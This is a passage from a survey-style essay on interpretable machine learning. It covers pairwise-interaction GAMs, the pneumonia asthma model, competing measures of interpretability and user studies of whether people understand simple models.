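A plain GAM still can't fit the table of debt and late payments. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, proposed adding a small number of terms that each depend on two features. They called the result a GA2M:

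$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

An EBM can also include such terms. After fitting a curve for each feature, the algorithm tests how much each pair of features would reduce the remaining errors, and trains terms for the best few. A user can read a pair term from a heat map, which has one feature on each axis and shows the contribution by colour.

With centred terms, a model of this kind fits the lender's table exactly:

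| Borrower | Start | Debt | Late payments | Pair | Log-odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low debt, few late payments | −1.75 | −0.45 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −2.20 | 10% |
| High debt, few late payments | −1.75 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Low debt, many late payments | −1.75 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −2.20 | 10% |
| High debt, many late payments | −1.75 | +0.45 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.40 | 40% |

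The predictions are right, but the contributions are easy to misread. The borrower in the second row has the same risk as somebody with low debt and few late payments. Her high debt adds 0.45, but the pair term cancels the difference. A user who looked only at the debt curve would wrongly conclude that her debt counted against her.

This problem grows with the number of pairs. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a GA2M that predicts hourly bike rentals. The hour of the day appears in one curve and seven heat maps, so no single graph shows how the hour affects rentals. The model also doesn't give the hour a contribution of its own, because each pair term is shared by two features.

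### Combining trees and curves

The same paper proposes conditionally additive local models, or CALMs, which give a feature several curves and use simple conditions to choose between them. In the bike example, the hour has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An ordinary GAM would average the two patterns into a single curve that describes neither commuters nor weekend riders.

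To find the conditions, the method first trains a complex model that users don't need to understand. It checks how much each feature's effect in that model varies from case to case, and grows a small tree for each feature that divides the cases into regions where the effect is more uniform. It drops trees that add little, then fits one curve per region to the data. By default, a feature can have at most four curves.

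In a CALM, changing one input can also change the contribution of another. The temperature curve in the bike model changes between 6 and 7 am, so moving a case from 6 to 7 also changes the contribution of temperature. The graph for the hour marks this with a dotted line, and crossing the line adds between 36 and 334 rentals on top of what the hour's own curve shows. The way a CALM divides credit between inputs can also be arbitrary. A CALM could fit the lender's table with two curves for late payments, one flat and one rising, and no effect of debt, or equally well with two curves for debt. The high-risk borrower's extra 1.79 would be due entirely to late payments in the first version and entirely to debt in the second.

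Across 24 data sets, CALMs did better than an EBM without pair terms on 11 and about the same on the rest. They did worse than an EBM with pair terms on 11 and better on one. CALMs seem to be a reasonable compromise for people who find heat maps hard to use, but not a replacement for pair terms in general.

Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, replace the cut-offs in a decision tree with curves. An ordinary tree sends a case left or right depending on whether a feature is above a cut-off. In their Shape Generalized Trees, the direction depends on whether a curve is above zero at the feature's value. One test can therefore send both very low and very high values to the left and everything in between to the right. The training method cuts the feature's range into intervals, then assigns them to branches so that the resulting groups are as unmixed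 as possible.

On an artificial example, this reduced a tree with six tests to one with two. On 26 real data sets, average accuracy was 86.3 percent, compared with 85.2 for CART, and rose to 87.8 when tests could have three branches. However, a less greedy way of training ordinary trees reached 86.2, so the gain from curves is small with two branches. Upadhya and Cohen accept that each test becomes harder to read, and have not yet studied whether people find the smaller trees easier overall.

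### The pneumonia model

The best-known example of a readable model exposing a fault comes from hospital data. In the mid-1990s, a large American project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but a method that learned if-then rules produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, the pattern Lipton described. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) traces this pattern to the hospitals' practice of sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

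The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern, such as retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the networks could have rated them as low-risk for that reason. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could remove it by changing one weight.

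Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM and a GA2M on one of the project's data sets. It has 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and 46 features. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
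| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (many trees added up) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The differences are small. The comparison doesn't include a neural network, but the original neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this data set, so they would score about the same as the GA2M.

The GA2M has 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. Its asthma term lowers the predicted risk, as expected by then. More interestingly, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower it. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care. According to the AAAS talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern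 too, but nobody noticed because the rule-learning method produced no rule for it. The missed chest pain pattern supports the project's caution much better than the asthma pattern alone, which the researchers already knew how to fix.

Other graphs revealed oddities in the records. The heart rate curve is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because everyone with a normal heart rate was recorded as 0, which left no patients in that range. The age curve jumps at 67, which might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and again at 86, which is harder to explain. One heat map shows that risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest.

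A user can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting the feature and retraining would be less reliable, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from correlated features such as chronic lung disease. Accuracy on held-back patients wouldn't show that the term needs repair, since those patients had received the same special care. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers. It needs repair only if doctors use it to decide on treatment.

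### What a repair can cost

The earthquake study by Hsiao and colleagues measured how such repairs affect accuracy. Their EBM predicts where the ground slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, using five features from 7,291 sites. Its curve for groundwater depth lowers the predicted risk where the water is less than 0.7 metres down, although shallow groundwater should make sliding more likely. Only 21 training sites had water that shallow, and the ground slid at two of them. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, protected the other 19.

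Hsiao and colleagues replaced the curves for groundwater, shaking and distance to the river with ones that agreed with physics, and corrected parts of the related heat maps. Accuracy fell from 80 to 75 percent, and false alarms rose from 6.9 to 12.2 percent of test sites. At one site 90 metres from a river, the term for distance and shaking changed from −3.7 to +3.2, which turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. They argue that the original model was right for the wrong reason. They may be right, but all their test sites come from the same earthquake, so the test can't show which version would do better in the next one.

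### Do different methods draw the same curves?

People who inspect a curve for faults need to know whether its shape comes from the data or from the method used to fit it. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained GAMs on ten data sets with several methods. Four of the methods had average AUCs within 0.002 of each other, but their curves often differed. On the Broward County data, a spline model showed a strong effect of race on the risk of reoffending. A greedy version of the EBM, which updates whichever feature helps most at each step, showed almost none. Its AUC was 0.745, against 0.743 for the spline model, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer one curve over the other.

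Even with a flat curve for race, the greedy model may still treat races differently by using features correlated with race. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend the ordinary EBM for finding bias, because it is trained on each feature in turn and so uses every feature to some extent.

The smoothness of a model's curves also affects what a user can see. In a set of intensive care records, somebody had filled in missing values of a lung function measure with the average, 332. Doctors usually skip this measurement in healthier patients, so the risk drops sharply at exactly 332. The EBM's curve shows the drop, but the spline is too smooth to follow it and underestimates the risk for patients with nearby values. The EBM's curve for blood pressure also dips near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds.

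Chang and colleagues also created artificial outcomes from known curves, so that they could compare each method's result with the right answer. Methods generally did best on data generated by a model of their own kind. When the true blood pressure curve was smooth, the EBM's curve still jumped suddenly at 225, so a jagged curve is not necessarily the true one. Chang and colleagues favour tree-based methods overall, but in the hardest of these tests the EBM recovered the true curves only slightly better than splines did.

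More data or better software won't always settle such disagreements. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example in which one feature is almost exactly the square of another. A model could use either feature with similar prediction error (0.528 or 0.539). It would show a curve for the feature it used and nothing for the other. The lender's two late-payment counts raised the same problem, except that the relation between these features is curved.

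In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) derive confidence intervals for each EBM curve without retraining the model many times, as is usually needed. A user can then see whether a bump in a curve might be due to chance in the sample, such as the apparent drop in pneumonia risk after age 100, where there are very few patients. But even if the interval around an EBM's curve for race is narrow, an equally accurate spline model could have a quite different curve.

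## Why are some models more interpretable than others, and is there a single scale?

A decision tree with four leaves is easy to read, but one with a thousand isn't, even though both use the same kind of tests. No exact number of leaves separates the two. If people can read a tree with 20 leaves, they can presumably read one with 21, and the same goes for each leaf added after that.

Räz takes this as a reason to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. A yes-or-no concept would need an exact limit on the size of a readable tree, but on a graded view a tree just becomes less interpretable as it grows. A model is therefore not necessarily interpretable just because it is a decision tree. With no limit on its size, a tree can fit any finite set of training cases perfectly, however complicated the pattern.

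Models may not all fit on a single scale of interpretability. They seem to differ the way books do. One book can be hard to read because it is long and another because its sentences are dense, and there may be no answer to which is harder.

### Four dimensions

Räz asks how well a person can grasp the whole function that a trained model computes. In general, this gets harder when there are more inputs, when the model itself is larger, when the effect of a single feature is more curved, and when features interact in larger groups or more complicated ways. Three invented models show how these dimensions can conflict:

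| | Linear model | Small tree (three levels) | Large tree (ten levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features used | 40 | Up to 7 | Up to 1,023 |
| Size | 41 numbers | Up to 7 tests and 8 leaves | Up to 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves |
| Effect of one feature | Straight line | Jumps | Jumps |
| Interactions | None | Up to 3 features at once | Up to 10 features at once |
| Work for one decision | 40 multiplications and a sum | 3 tests | 10 tests |

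The small tree is at least as simple as the large one in every row, so we can call it more interpretable. The linear model is harder to rank. It has no interactions or curves, but it uses far more features than the small tree, and working out a score by hand takes 40 multiplications, while the small tree takes three yes-or-no questions.

Räz argues against measuring interpretability by counting interactions, because people can read small trees even when they contain interactions between several features. Each of these interactions is a short series of yes-or-no questions, so it is easier to follow than the number of features suggests. The argument for counting is that a graph can show the joint effect of two features but hardly that of three.

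The large tree is easy to read locally but hard to read globally. One decision takes only ten tests, but reading all 1,024 paths at a minute each would take 17 hours, and hardly anyone would remember the first path by the end. Reading the linear model's 40 weights covers the whole model, whereas reading one path through a tree reveals nothing about the others. Räz therefore says that people grasp linear functions from the bottom up, starting from any one point, but have to grasp trees from the top down, starting with how the tree divides up all the cases.

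The same kind of conflict arises between GAMs and multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS builds its score from bent lines, which typically contribute nothing until a feature passes a threshold and then rise steadily. It can also multiply these pieces together to represent some interactions, which a GAM can't do. But MARS allows only simple shapes, while a GAM allows almost any curve. MARS chooses its final model by balancing accuracy against a complexity penalty that counts both extra variables and extra splits. Räz points out that no theory determines how much each should count, so the user has to make a practical choice.

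The four dimensions do agree at the extremes. A model that gives every applicant the same risk is as interpretable as a model can be, and large neural networks do badly on all four. The dimensions also agree when somebody simplifies a model without complicating it elsewhere, for example by pruning a branch from a tree. They conflict mostly when we compare moderately simple models of different kinds, such as a long scorecard and a short tree.

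### What depends on the reader

Even a tiny model is of little use to someone who doesn't know what its features mean. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, count decision trees and additive models as uninterpretable when their inputs are individual pixels. A tree that sorts cats from dogs might branch on whether pixel 4,817 is brighter than a certain value. Anyone could check this and follow the path to a leaf, but they wouldn't learn whether the tree's decision depended on a snout, an ear or the carpet.

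Readers also differ in the kinds of function they can think about. Barbiero and colleagues imagine a student who can reason only about weighted sums and a researcher who can also reason about bent lines. Take the earlier case in which the risk is 40 percent for borrowers with exactly one of two problems and 10 percent for everyone else. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if a borrower has the problem in question and 0 otherwise. The researcher can then write the log-odds of default as

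$$-2.20 + 1.79x_1 + 1.79x_2 - 3.58\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

The last term is zero unless the borrower has both problems, in which case it cancels the two terms before it. No weighted sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives these risks, so the student cannot represent the model correctly. If she learned about bent lines, the model would become more interpretable to her without changing.

The reader's purpose matters as well. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it hinders particular goals, namely making sure that a model works beyond the setting it came from and helping doctors make good decisions with it. These goals can favour different models. A doctor who wants to know whether to overrule one prediction could do quite well with the ten-level tree, since she only has to check ten tests. An engineer who wants to know whether the same tree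 relies on the habits of one hospital would have to search all of it.

Finally, interpretability depends on whether people can see the model. Gambhir and colleagues treat access, published code, documentation and the ability to retrain a model as separate from how simple its mathematics is. If the toy lender keeps its formula secret, its staff can interpret the model easily, but applicants can't interpret it, however simple it is, unless the lender publishes the formula.

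### Ranking the types of model

Gambhir and colleagues nevertheless offer a rough ranking for physicists, which they stress is subjective. Proprietary models that users can't inspect come last. Deep neural networks are "barely interpretable", and simpler machine learning methods, such as clustering and ensembles of decision trees, are "somewhat interpretable". Formulas with a few adjustable numbers, including classical laws such as Newton's law of gravity, rank highest. A physicist can see from the form of Newton's law that closed orbits are possible, without doing a detailed calculation.

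The ranking combines access and structure in a single scale, so a secret three-line scorecard would rank below a published neural network with a billion weights. That order is reasonable for an outsider choosing between them, but it would mislead someone deciding which model to publish.

Gambhir and colleagues also compare interpretability to description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete description of a model. This explains why a formula is usually more interpretable than a neural network, but one of their own analogies suggests that description length can't fully account for interpretability. They liken deep networks to pseudo-random number generators, whose outputs a person could work out in principle but not in practice. The code for such a generator may fit on one line, so a model can have a very short description and still be almost impossible to predict without running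 it.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a spectrum based on a model's constraints rather than its type. It runs from fully transparent models, in which people understand how all the variables jointly relate to each other, to models with only light constraints, such as a rule that the prediction must rise when a certain feature rises. A neural network whose predicted risk can never fall when late payments increase would be a little more interpretable than one without this constraint, although both would fall under deep learning in the physics ranking.

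Rudin's spectrum seems more useful to a developer, who can add constraints one at a time. But it has the same difficulty in the middle, where someone still has to decide whether to limit a model to five features or let it use 40 and require each to have a steadily rising effect.

### How hard is it to answer questions about a model?

One way to compare models more precisely is to measure how much computation it takes to answer exact questions about their decisions, instead of how easily a person can understand them. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares types of model this way.

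Suppose a scorecard adds 4 points for three or more late payments, 3 for high debt, 2 for a new job and 1 for having no savings. The lender refuses anyone with 5 points or more. An applicant with all four problems has 10 points, and might ask:

- **What is the smallest change that would get me approved?** She would have to fix two problems. Without the late payments she would still have 6 points, but without the high debt as well she would have 3.
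- **What is the smallest set of facts that forces a refusal?** Her late payments and high debt add up to 7 points, which is enough whatever the other features are. No single feature is enough.
- **How often does the card refuse people with this many late payments?** The other three features have eight possible combinations, and the card refuses seven of them.

For linear models, a computer can answer the first two questions quickly, even with thousands of features. It ranks the features by how much they contribute to the decision and works down from the top. The third question is much harder in general. If one of 40 features is fixed, the other 39 can be combined in about 550 billion ways, and nobody knows a fast way to get the exact count for every linear model.

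This table summarises the results of Barceló and colleagues. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. "Hard" means no method can guarantee this, assuming standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP.

| Question | Linear models | Decision trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Smallest set of features that forces the decision | Easy | Hard | Harder still |
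| Whether a given set of features forces the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Share of cases with given features that get a certain output | Hard | Easy | Hard |

Neural networks are never easier than linear models or trees, which agrees with what most people believe. But linear models are easier on one question and trees on another, so even this measure doesn't produce a single ranking.

Small whole-number weights, like the points on the scorecards that hospitals use, make counting easy for a linear model, so they help computers as well as people. A computer can also approximate the count quickly for any linear model, but not for neural networks in general.

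The questions are already hard for neural networks with only a few layers, so to compare shallow and deep networks, Barceló and colleagues looked more finely at how the difficulty of finding a small change depends on the size of that change. If a further conjecture holds and the weights have a limited number of digits, finding such a change is in this sense strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

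By this measure, combining simple models can produce one that is hard to explain. People often treat an ensemble of trees as a black box, although Gambhir and colleagues put it on the more interpretable side. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that ensembles remain hard to explain even if each tree is tiny. If an ensemble has only a few trees, several types of question about it are manageable to answer, however large the trees are. But combining just two linear models makes all the questions they studied hard to answer.

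This last difficulty arises only when somebody searches through the enormous number of alternative applicants to find, say, the smallest set of facts that forces a refusal. A clerk scoring a single applicant wouldn't notice it, because she could fill in two scorecards and combine their results almost as easily as she could fill in one. Complexity theory measures how hard the search is, while simulatability is the ease of stepping through one calculation.

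An answer about a whole model can also be easy to compute without helping people understand the model much. For linear models, finding the smallest set of features that determines the prediction in every case is harder than finding the smallest set for one case. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* shows that the opposite is true for decision trees and neural networks. For a tree, the set for every case is easy to find because it contains exactly the features that can ever change the prediction. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, point out that this set often includes nearly every feature, so it isn't very informative.

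They also study the looser question of which features settle the outcome with a certain probability, averaged over a data set. A computer can quickly find a set of such features from which none can be dropped, even for a neural network. The corresponding question about one decision is hard for a computer to answer even for a tree. It seems sensible to conclude that a computer can find some useful facts about a network that no person can read. Judging interpretability by speed of computation alone would instead imply that neural networks are in one respect more interpretable as a whole than trees are case by case.

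These results also concern the worst case for a whole type of model, so they can't show that a tree with eight leaves is easier to interpret than one with 1,024, even though it clearly is. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for the properties that make particular models easy or hard to interpret. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) does this by examining whether questions become manageable when, for example, the explanation is short or the model has few rules. This accounts better for the sizes people care about, but it still ignores what the features mean, so a tree that tests pixels gets the same result as a tree of the same shape that tests late payments.

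### Measures that include the reader

Barbiero and colleagues want a mathematical definition that keeps the reader in. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries:

1. The user can correctly predict the model's outputs.
2. The model keeps only the information in the input that matters for the task.
3. The model's concepts mean the same to the model as they do to the user.
4. The model computes a kind of function that the user can reason about.

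They consider the first condition essential but insufficient, partly because nobody could check it directly. Even a 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white image has 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) possible versions. The other conditions are meant to make checking manageable by replacing the pixels with a few meaningful concepts and the model with a familiar kind of function.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a related paper by several of the same researchers, defines three conditions based on similar ideas and scores a model on each. A score is zero when the model satisfies the condition and higher when it doesn't.

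For the first score, the model and the user have to put things in the same order. If the user thinks one picture is redder than another, the model should agree. The researchers showed pairs of increasingly red images to two models that handle both pictures and text, and asked which was redder. The answer sometimes changed when the images swapped places, so the models didn't have a consistent ordering of redness and couldn't reliably match the user's.

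The second score measures whether small changes in the output can all be traced to changes in concepts that the user shares. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. For Steerling-8B, a language model built around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts, the score fell below 0.1 once the 500 most active concepts were included. That is a good result for a model of this size, but 500 concepts are far too many for a person to inspect for each word the model produces.

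The third score measures how far the model departs from functions the user can follow. For someone who can follow only straight lines, the score is based on the second derivative, which is zero for a straight line and 2 for $c^2$. Like a weight, this number depends on the units. If $c$ is a length in metres, measuring it in centimetres changes the score from 2 to 0.0002, although the curve is the same. Developers can use the score to flatten one model's curves during training, but comparing scores between models requires fixing the units first.

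A developer who uses these measures gets three numbers with no natural way to add them, so Räz's problem of trading off dimensions applies here too. The paper combines the numbers in training by giving each a multiplier, but there is no reason to think the multipliers reflect how much a misunderstood concept matters to a reader compared with a curved effect.

Before anyone can calculate how interpretable a model is, somebody has to specify the user's concepts and the functions the user can follow. Barbiero and colleagues assume that this information is given. They discuss the objection that interpretability can't have a universal mathematical definition because it depends on the user and the task, and they reply that their definition takes the user into account. This is a fair defense of the definition, but a definition that depends on the user can rank models differently for different users,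 and specifying what a user understands requires evidence about people.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, tried to get such evidence. They generated 1,000 mathematical formulas and wrote multiple-choice questions about them, such as what a formula's output would be for certain inputs, or whether it could ever be negative. They received 334 responses to an online survey, with eight answers each. For each group of similar formulas, they multiplied the share of correct answers by how confident people were, and fitted a linear model to the results:

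score = 79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (non-arithmetic operations) − 4.5 × (non-arithmetic operations applied directly to one another)

Adding a number to a formula introduces two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9 points. Taking the sine of the whole formula lowers it by 4.1 points, or by 8.6 if the formula already has an operation such as a square root on the outside. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to how well these people understood a formula, because some operations are much harder to follow than others.

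Virgolin and colleagues based this single scale on survey responses rather than assumptions. But it explains only about half of the variation in the scores, and they had just 73 groups of formulas to fit it to. They recruited respondents through university departments and a Reddit forum for casual mathematics, so the respondents were probably more comfortable with mathematical functions such as sine than most loan applicants are.

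The scale also doesn't work for formulas much larger than the small ones in the survey. Written out in full, the 40-feature linear model has 161 symbols and 80 operations, so it scores 6.9. A linear model with 100 features would score about −101, although the lowest possible score in the survey was zero. The scale may work well for choosing between short formulas, which is how Virgolin and colleagues used it, but it can't compare a formula with a tree.

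### Is the concept needed at all?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms, which makes them hard to use in solving the problems that made people want interpretability. Krishnan also argued that interpretability is often only a means to other ends, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve those ends. For example, a regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination could compare refusal rates for similar applicants from different groups without examining the model.

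Räz agrees that interpretability isn't one uniform thing, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He compares it to mathematical proof. Mathematicians use very different methods to prove different theorems, yet they can check fairly easily whether a given proof is acceptable. Similarly, we can say clearly what someone understands about a GAM when they can see that it adds its terms together and can read each curve, even though they would understand a tree in a different way.

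The comparison supports Räz only up to a point. It shows that interpretability can have a clear meaning for each type of model. But a proof is either valid or not, so nobody needs to decide whether a proof in geometry is more valid than one in algebra. People choosing between a tree and a GAM do need to compare how interpretable the two are, and to do that they have to say who will read the model and what that reader wants to find out.

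Räz also thinks interpretability is valuable in itself, because the other questions about a model depend on knowing how it behaves. Krishnan could reply that this knowledge is only a means to an end, and that a well-chosen test would often provide enough of it.

In the pneumonia project, interpretability was indeed a means to an end, which was keeping patients safe. But the researchers could test directly only for dangers they had already thought of, and the chest pain pattern apparently wasn't one of them. Krishnan's advice therefore works best when people can say in advance what might be wrong with a model. When they can't, they need a model they can read in full. A tree with a thousand leaves would then be a poor choice, even if each decision took only ten tests.

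## Do people understand the models that are called interpretable?

The sleep apnea card has only five lines, yet when doctors restated it as a rule in words, their rule left out some of the women the card flags. Evidently, people can misread even a short model. To find out how often people read models correctly, researchers have given them models and tested what they can do with them.

### Predicting, changing and catching errors

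Many of these tests follow *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim suggest experiments with people on simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what must change for the model to give a different output. Other researchers also test whether people notice the model's mistakes.

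The toy lender's applicant had two late payments. A clerk passes the first test by adding up her points, getting 18, and answering "refuse". He passes the second by seeing that with only one late payment, she would have exactly the 30 points she needs. To catch a mistake, he needs to know something the model doesn't use. Suppose another applicant has the same accounts and debts but no late payments, and that she lost her job last week. The formula gives her 42 points and approves her. The clerk can object only if he knows about the job and realises that the formula ignores it.

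Some studies set easier tasks. They may tell people what has changed in the input and ask only whether the output changes too, so someone who guesses is right about half the time. Or they may ask people to check whether a stated output follows from the model's rules, which tests whether they can read the rules but not whether they can tell when the rules give a wrong answer. Comparing the percentage of correct answers between studies is therefore risky.

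Another test is to ask people how the model works. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) asked participants to predict an AI's decisions about unfamiliar graphs of measurements over time, and then to describe the rule behind the decisions. Participants who did well at one task didn't always do well at the other. This may be partly because such rules are hard to put into words. The scoring was also generous, since a brief mention of "peaks" could count as a correct description.

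Prediction tests are least informative when the features mean nothing to the people being tested. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 people which move a decision tree would choose in the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The tree tests numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, for example by checking whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. As with the tree that tested pixels, people can reach the right leaf without learning what the tree is responding to. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features lack clear meanings.

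### Pricing flats in New York

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total, and registered their hypotheses before each one. They recruited the participants online and asked them to estimate the prices of flats on Manhattan's Upper West Side with the help of a linear model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. Some people got a model that used only bathrooms and floor area, and others got one that used all eight. Within each group, half could see the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and half only the predicted price. The researchers chose flats for which the two models gave the same rounded price, with one exception. Any difference in how people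 behaved therefore had to come from how the model looked to them.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats. For each of twelve new flats, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. One group had no model.

The last two flats were traps. The first had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and was the only flat the two models priced differently. The second, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so the second and third bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000.

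As the researchers expected, people were best at guessing the model's predictions when they saw the weights of the two-feature model. But people who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights. Seeing a model's formula can therefore make its output harder to predict if the formula is too long.

Being able to predict the two-feature model didn't make people follow it more closely. On ordinary flats, their estimates were about as far from the model's price as those of people with the hidden eight-feature model, though they would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted its price. They did rate their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale.

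Most surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its far too high price for the three-bathroom flat than people who couldn't. For the two-bathroom flat, seeing the weights didn't significantly change how far people departed from the model's price, but it made their estimates of the real price worse. People with no model estimated that flat's price most accurately.

One possible reason was that the participants didn't know Manhattan's prices. In the second experiment, 750 new people judged the same flats with prices cut to a tenth, close to the American median. The main results were the same, although the small difference in confidence was no longer significant.

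The third experiment, with 1,000 people, came out differently. This time everyone priced all twelve flats before hearing about a model, and then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ is the revised one and $m$ is the model's price. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the visible two-feature model as to the hidden eight-feature one. But those who saw the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting the prices of the odd flats.

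### Too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing a model's weights overloads people with information, so they miss what is odd about a flat. In the third experiment, people looked at each flat and priced it themselves before they saw any weights, so they were more likely to have noticed the extra bathrooms.

Another possible cause is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. Those who saw the weights could work out that the model would give a high price, but those who didn't apparently assumed that it would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. That low guess may then have pulled their own estimate down towards a sensible price, in which case they did better partly because they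 had misunderstood the model.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload account. It used only the two-feature model and left out the guessing step, which removed that source of anchoring. Half the participants saw a red message warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom flat, and of an even stranger flat with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. With the message, people corrected the prices better, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

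This is good evidence that people who saw the weights were overlooking the odd layouts, and that anchoring on their own guesses wasn't the only cause. It is weaker evidence that they were overloaded, because the warning would have helped whatever the reason for overlooking the layouts, and a model with two weights gives people little to take in. Some people may instead have checked that the sum was right and accepted the price for that reason.

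Visible weights did help the researchers. They designed the trap flats by reading the model and seeing that it put too high a price on bathrooms, and they say this would have been harder with a black box. The caution in the pneumonia project also came from reading a model to find faults before anyone used it. But the weights seem to get in the way when people price one flat after another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the weights until someone asks for them, warning users about unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first.

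The experiments cover only one type of model and one task. Participants given the two-feature model also saw six facts that it ignored, and they may have thought it too crude to follow. In the eight-feature model, the weight for the total number of rooms was negative because bedrooms and bathrooms had separate weights. Weights of correlated features can mislead in this way, and participants could easily have taken this one for a mistake.

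### Working through a model by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared three types of model in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. They then analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple check and said they had really tried. The features were labelled only with letters. For the regression and the network, people filled in a worksheet that told them what to multiply and add.

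They then had to say what the output would be if one of the inputs changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no space to redo it. The table shows how many answered correctly:

| | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The answers were yes or no, so someone guessing would get each question right 50 percent of the time and both right about 25 percent of the time. This makes the results for logistic regression poorer than they look. If everyone who couldn't work out the first answer guessed, only about 27 percent of people worked it out for logistic regression, compared with 54 percent for the tree and 20 percent for the network.

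On the first question, the difference between the regression and the network wasn't statistically significant. This makes sense, because with a worksheet the task is mostly arithmetic, and a person can do the arithmetic of a small network without understanding what it means. The second question is a better test of understanding. People answered it much faster, so they were probably judging the effect of the change instead of recalculating everything. They did about as well as before with the regression, but no better than chance with the network.

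Slack and colleagues also tested whether the number of operations a computer performs to run a model predicts how well people do. In a tree, each test counts as three operations, and reaching the leaf adds two more, so a case that passes through 5 tests takes 17 operations.

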